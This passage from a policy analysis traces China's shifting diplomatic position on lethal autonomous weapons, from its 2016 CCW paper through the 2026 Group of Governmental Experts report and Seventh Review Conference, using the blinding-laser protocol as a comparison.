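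Other military lasers remain legal. Article 3 exempts blindness that is a side effect of legitimate use, including use against optical equipment, so armies kept their range-finders and target designators. They also kept lasers that dazzle temporarily. Lasers meant to kill are lawful too, which Crootof (2015) calls "morally bizarre" in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*.

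Protocol IV does not prohibit states from developing, producing or stockpiling blinding lasers. Negotiators considered a production ban and dropped it. Doswald-Beck, who took part for the ICRC, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that ten states wanted the ban and four objected that it would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed the ban on transfers, which succeeded because most delegations feared that a party would pass the weapons to a state outside the treaty.

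China had helped to tighten the protocol on blinding lasers that it later chose as its model. In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, was marketing a "Portable Laser Disturber" whose sales leaflet advertised its ability to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. When the conference opened in Vienna that September, it was unclear whether China would support a protocol, but on the first day it agreed to negotiate. It later opposed a German draft that banned only *ordering* troops to blind people, because the wording would not cover a soldier who did it on his own initiative. Afterwards there were signs that Norinco had withdrawn the laser, so the protocol apparently cost the company some business. In May 1996, as Human Rights Watch notes, China praised the protocol for prohibiting an inhumane weapon "before it had actually been used".

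The history of Protocol IV also bears on China's insistence that definition come first. The negotiators in Vienna started with a draft and argued about the definition as they went. The United States wanted to ban lasers "specifically" designed to blind. France took the word to mean "exclusively", while the United Kingdom preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators spelled out what the Americans meant, and they had the wording by 5 October, nine days after the talks began. Experts had been studying the weapon since 1989, so the precedent supports careful preparation, but not the idea that states must agree on a definition before they can negotiate.

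China could reply that lasers were easier to ban. Crootof argues that the laser ban worked partly because it was clear and narrow and states knew what they were giving up, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad and novel class with unique military advantages. Human Rights Watch accepts that the class is much broader, but thinks the greater danger makes an early ban more urgent. Crootof is more convincing on whether a ban is likely to succeed, which is a separate question from whether one is desirable.

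China could consistently want a protocol and want to define its subject first, but these positions together committed it to very little, because the protocol could wait until everyone agreed on a definition. In July 2022, China was still calling definition the key to any practical control measures (China 2022).

### A ban on use and a ban on development

China's sentence about a protocol refers to "issues related to the use of LAWS" and does not contain the word "ban", so it could mean restrictions, such as keeping the weapons out of towns. The comparison with Protocol IV suggests a prohibition. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) quotes campaigners' notes from sixteen months later in which China supports a ban but stresses that it is "limited to use only".

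A ban on use would forbid a commander to send the hunting drone into battle, but a government could still design it, test it, build thousands and train crews to operate them. A ban on development would also apply to laboratories, test ranges and factories. A close copy of Protocol IV would stop a state from selling the drone abroad, but a protocol that dealt strictly with use might not.

The practical argument for banning only use is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for blinding lasers. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, a lethal robot may differ from a non-lethal one by a few lines of code or a switch. The owner could remove the feature before an inspection and put it back afterwards. But violations of a ban on use would also be hard to detect. A soldier killed by an autonomous drone has the same wounds as one killed by a remotely piloted drone, whereas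 a blinded soldier is evidence that someone used a blinding laser.

The argument against banning only the use of autonomous weapons is that the weapons would still exist. Rivals would have to plan for them, so an arms race could continue, and a government losing a war would have them ready to use.

Protocol IV did not ban the production of blinding lasers, yet the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted one while the Vienna talks were still going on, and Doswald-Beck knew of no surviving programme elsewhere. A laser made to blind people has little value to an army that is forbidden to use it. A ban on the use of LAWS would probably do much less to discourage production, because the owner of an autonomous drone can fly it by remote control and turn the autonomy on later.

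The paper does not mention verification either, although China supported verifying the ban on biological weapons. Less than a month earlier, on 17 November 2016, China told the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention that the best way to strengthen that treaty was a binding protocol with a verification mechanism, according to *Correspondents' Reports*.

### Parts III and IV: caution and more meetings

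China opens Part III with a military advantage of LAWS, writing that they adapt well to their surroundings and suit very dangerous missions, especially under threat from nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This argument applies to unmanned machines in general, since a remotely controlled robot also keeps soldiers away from contamination, but it shows that China saw some value in the technology.

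China then warns that LAWS will lower "the threshold and cost of war" and make wars more frequent. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, observes that supporters of a complete ban use the same argument. It is the only objection in China's paper that better engineering would not answer, and a more capable weapon might even make war more tempting. The paper contains nothing like China's 2015 remark about "cold-blooded killing", nor any other claim that machines should not kill people however well they do it.

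Part III also says that LAWS "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". Part II had treated this ability only as doubtful. Perhaps China meant that current machines fail and future ones might not, or perhaps the translator was careless. If the ability is only in doubt, testing might settle the question, and a reviewer could approve one weapon and reject another. If LAWS cannot make the distinction, using them anywhere near civilians is already unlawful, and a new protocol would mainly confirm that.

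The recommendation is milder than the warnings. "Pending an appropriate solution", China asks states to exercise caution in using LAWS and above all to prevent "their indiscriminate use against civilians". The call for caution sets no specific limit, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians. China did not propose a moratorium on use or ask anyone to slow development, although a state that believed these weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians might have been expected to support a moratorium like the one Heyns proposed in 2013.

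In Part IV, a single sentence, China welcomes the progress made in the CCW and supports further in-depth discussion there "in the form of expert meetings". It does not repeat its 2015 suggestion that other forums might take up the subject. The phrase "expert meetings" is puzzling, because China had endorsed a GGE at the preparatory committee three months earlier. China may have used the words loosely, since a GGE is also a meeting of experts. Taken literally, they describe the informal format of the previous three years, which had no power to negotiate. Human Rights Watch had urged states to use the Review Conference to adopt a negotiating mandate and to conclude a ban within one or two years. China did not ask for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, although it had just supported one.

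## What became of the paper's proposals

### The Review Conference's decision

The Fifth Review Conference went slightly further than China's paper had asked. On 16 December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, which was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). China had asked only for more expert meetings, whose chair reported on his own responsibility. The members of the GGE had to agree on a report to the parties' annual meeting. Like the expert meetings, the GGE could not negotiate a treaty.

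China had good reasons to accept the GGE. It had endorsed one at the preparatory committee, and the group's tasks included the working definition that China wanted to settle first. The choice of an Indian chair, after a French and a German one, also met China's request for geographical rotation. China had wanted the conference's declaration to play down weapons reviews. The declaration mentions them, but only in two general paragraphs that do not refer to LAWS.

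Little record remains of what China said at the review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference* shows that a Chinese delegate spoke in the general debate on 12 December and in both main committees the next day, but it lists only the speakers' names, and the Final Document does not summarise speeches. One of the committees was responsible for considering proposals for new protocols, so it was the obvious place to press for one on LAWS. None of the conference's nine decisions mentions such a protocol.

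The GGE started slowly. Too few states paid their contributions in time, so it met for only one week in 2017, in November.

### How others read the paper

Campaigners treated the paper as progress but not as support for a ban, which was fair because the text never mentions one. China was the first permanent member of the UN Security Council to say that LAWS needed new law, but at the end of the conference the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots left it off the list of 19 states that it counted as favouring a ban. The campaign added China in April 2018, after a Chinese delegate told the GGE that his government wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons. It noted beside the entry that China's call covered only use. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign at the time, kept the same qualification in its later count.

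Some analysts suspected that China was being vague on purpose. A CNAS analysis of April 2018 called China's approach "strategic ambiguity" and suggested that China was leaving itself room to develop the weapons while appearing to side with the states that wanted to ban them. Its most striking evidence was that China's air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms on the day the delegate spoke in Geneva. The competition was consistent with China's stated position, since a ban on use would allow it, but it shows why China might have wanted a ban that covered only use. It is harder to establish whether the 2016 paper was deliberately vague, because diplomats who had not yet agreed a policy with the army might have written much the same thing.

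Another explanation is that China hoped to restrain the United States, which was ahead in military robotics in 2016. Chinese military writers use the term "legal warfare" for using law to limit an opponent's freedom of action. China's approach to space weapons offers a parallel. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, promotes a draft treaty that China and Russia submitted in 2008 and revised in 2014. The draft would forbid states to put weapons in orbit or attack satellites, but would let them build and test ground-based missiles that can hit satellites. China had tested one in 2007. American officials have long objected that the draft does not cover these missiles.

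The parallel is suggestive, but the LAWS paper was a weak plan for restraining the United States. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and Washington had not asked for any new law, so China's support for a protocol could embarrass the United States but not restrict it.

China may also have been sincere. It had accepted the ban on blinding lasers even though a Chinese company was selling one. It also returned to the idea of a binding instrument in 2018, 2022 and 2025, by which time its technology had improved a great deal. If China had only wanted to slow a leading rival, it would have had less reason to keep raising the idea as it caught up. But it did little to pursue the idea. China helped write a treaty for space, but it has published no draft protocol on LAWS. Most likely, China would accept a narrow protocol but has never considered one urgent.

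### The proposals in China's later texts

| Year | Definition | Human role | Binding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Must come first, but China offers none | Needs a "strict definition" | Supports a protocol on use |
| 2018 | Five traits, including impossibility of termination | Existing phrases are too general | Wants a protocol banning use only |
| 2022 | The same five traits mark "unacceptable" weapons | "Acceptable" weapons are always under human control | Suggests considering a ban on weapons with all five traits |
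| 2025 | States should agree on "working characterisations" | Weapons stay under human control and people bear the responsibility | Supports negotiation "when the conditions are mature" |

**The definition.** In its position paper of April 2018 China finally described the weapons it had in mind. In July 2022 China repeated the description almost word for word:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
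2. Autonomy: no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions, scenario or target.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

In 2018 these traits described LAWS as a whole. By 2022 they described only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and China proposed prohibiting systems that had all five. Requiring all five makes the proposal very narrow. Even without a recall button, the hunting drone from the earlier illustration would not be prohibited if it attacked only people in uniform, or if its software stayed the same during the flight. China added that the list was not exhaustive, but any further required trait would narrow the prohibition further.

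Very few armies would want a weapon that fits the whole description, because a commander has little use for a machine that nobody can stop and that behaves in ways nobody foresaw. The ban would therefore require its members to give up almost nothing. However, Protocol IV was narrow too, and a ban on the worst cases could be a first step. China also asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and said that its two categories should not hold up work on the definition.

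The other category, "acceptable" weapons, may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Some weapons fit neither category. For example, a drone that attacks only soldiers but that nobody can recall is not "unacceptable", because it does not kill indiscriminately, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. This gap matters because armies might build such weapons.

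China's biggest retreat from its 2016 paper was on common rules. The paper had proposed a common protocol because weapons reviews varied from state to state. In 2022 China proposed a common rule for weapons that hardly anyone wants and national discretion for most others. It wanted countries to choose their own measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation", and warned that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine countries' legitimate defence.

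China quickly softened its objection to "meaningful human control". In 2018 it called that phrase and "human judgement" rather general, and asked states to clarify them. By 2022 it was using "human control" itself, and the 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office says that all relevant weapons systems must remain under human control and that people must take "the ultimate responsibility".

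China has thus adopted the campaigners' term "human control" without the word "meaningful", which is no more precise than the full phrase it rejected. The closest it has come to a strict definition is the 2022 requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, which an engineer can test. But being able to stop a weapon is different from choosing its targets, and a person watching fifty drones may not notice a mistake in time. The requirement could also be stricter than China intended. Drones are made autonomous partly so that they can keep operating when the enemy jams their radio link, and nobody can suspend them while it is jammed.

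**The binding instrument.** In 2022 China suggested that states consider a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", which may cover more than use. Its delegate had stressed in 2018 that the ban would be limited to use. China again cited Protocol IV as the example, however, and that protocol bans only use and transfer. If China did mean to prohibit development as well, it was extending the ban while narrowing the class of weapons covered.

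In October 2025 a Chinese delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that states should first seek consensus on working characterisations and the scope of regulation (*Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The delegate did not say who would judge when conditions were mature. This position is a little more flexible than that of 2016, when China made a definition the precondition for discussing anything else. China now accepts a looser "characterisation" and requires it only before negotiation.

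Two documents from the following month do not mention a binding instrument on LAWS. China's *Working paper* (2025), for the CCW's annual meeting, asks the GGE to continue within its mandate and make substantive progress "as soon as possible". The white paper calls a binding treaty "the fundamental solution" to an arms race in space, but for military AI it asks only for a governance framework based on broad consensus. The omission suggests that a LAWS protocol ranks well below a space treaty among China's aims. It is not a withdrawal, since much of the working paper is about landmines and the white paper covers every kind of arms control.

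### The talks in 2026

By then the GGE was working on a text. In 2023 the parties had told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Dutch chair drafted and revised the elements from 2024. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on that basis, and a year later more than 70 states supported doing so.

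The GGE adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The report describes LAWS as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. This description excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and timing.

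This description is much broader than China's five traits. It can cover a weapon even if someone can switch it off and it neither kills indiscriminately nor learns. The text lists the ability to stop a weapon, where feasible, as a safeguard rather than a defining trait, alongside limits on targets, duration and area and a responsible human command. China could have blocked the text, but it gave up little by letting it through because the GGE did not agree to prohibit the weapons it had described. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on the content of any bans or restrictions.

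On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on a LAWS instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports that China abstained and that the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

China appears to have declined to support the step it says it favours, less than two months after the GGE agreed on the kind of characterisation China had asked for. China could answer that the scope of regulation was still unsettled, as the ICRC's complaint confirms. It has also disliked arms control by majority vote since at least the Arms Trade Treaty, although this resolution would have left the negotiation to the CCW. Either objection would explain an abstention. But if 163 votes and an agreed characterisation do not make conditions mature, it is hard to see what would, other than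 the consent of the United States and Russia.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. According to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the chair had proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding text. Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate and leave the legal status open. Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted a draft protocol within a year.

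The parties settled on a mandate that does not contain the word "negotiate". The GGE will turn its elements into a full instrument, still without prejudging its nature, and report in 2028. That report must recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

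China's part in this is unclear. The Straits Times named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules before the conference, and ABC News reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Neither report mentions China, and the conference's final document does not name the states that objected. The result suits China's 2025 position, since the talks stay in the CCW and continue by consensus, and a protocol remains possible but is not yet being negotiated. The GGE next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.
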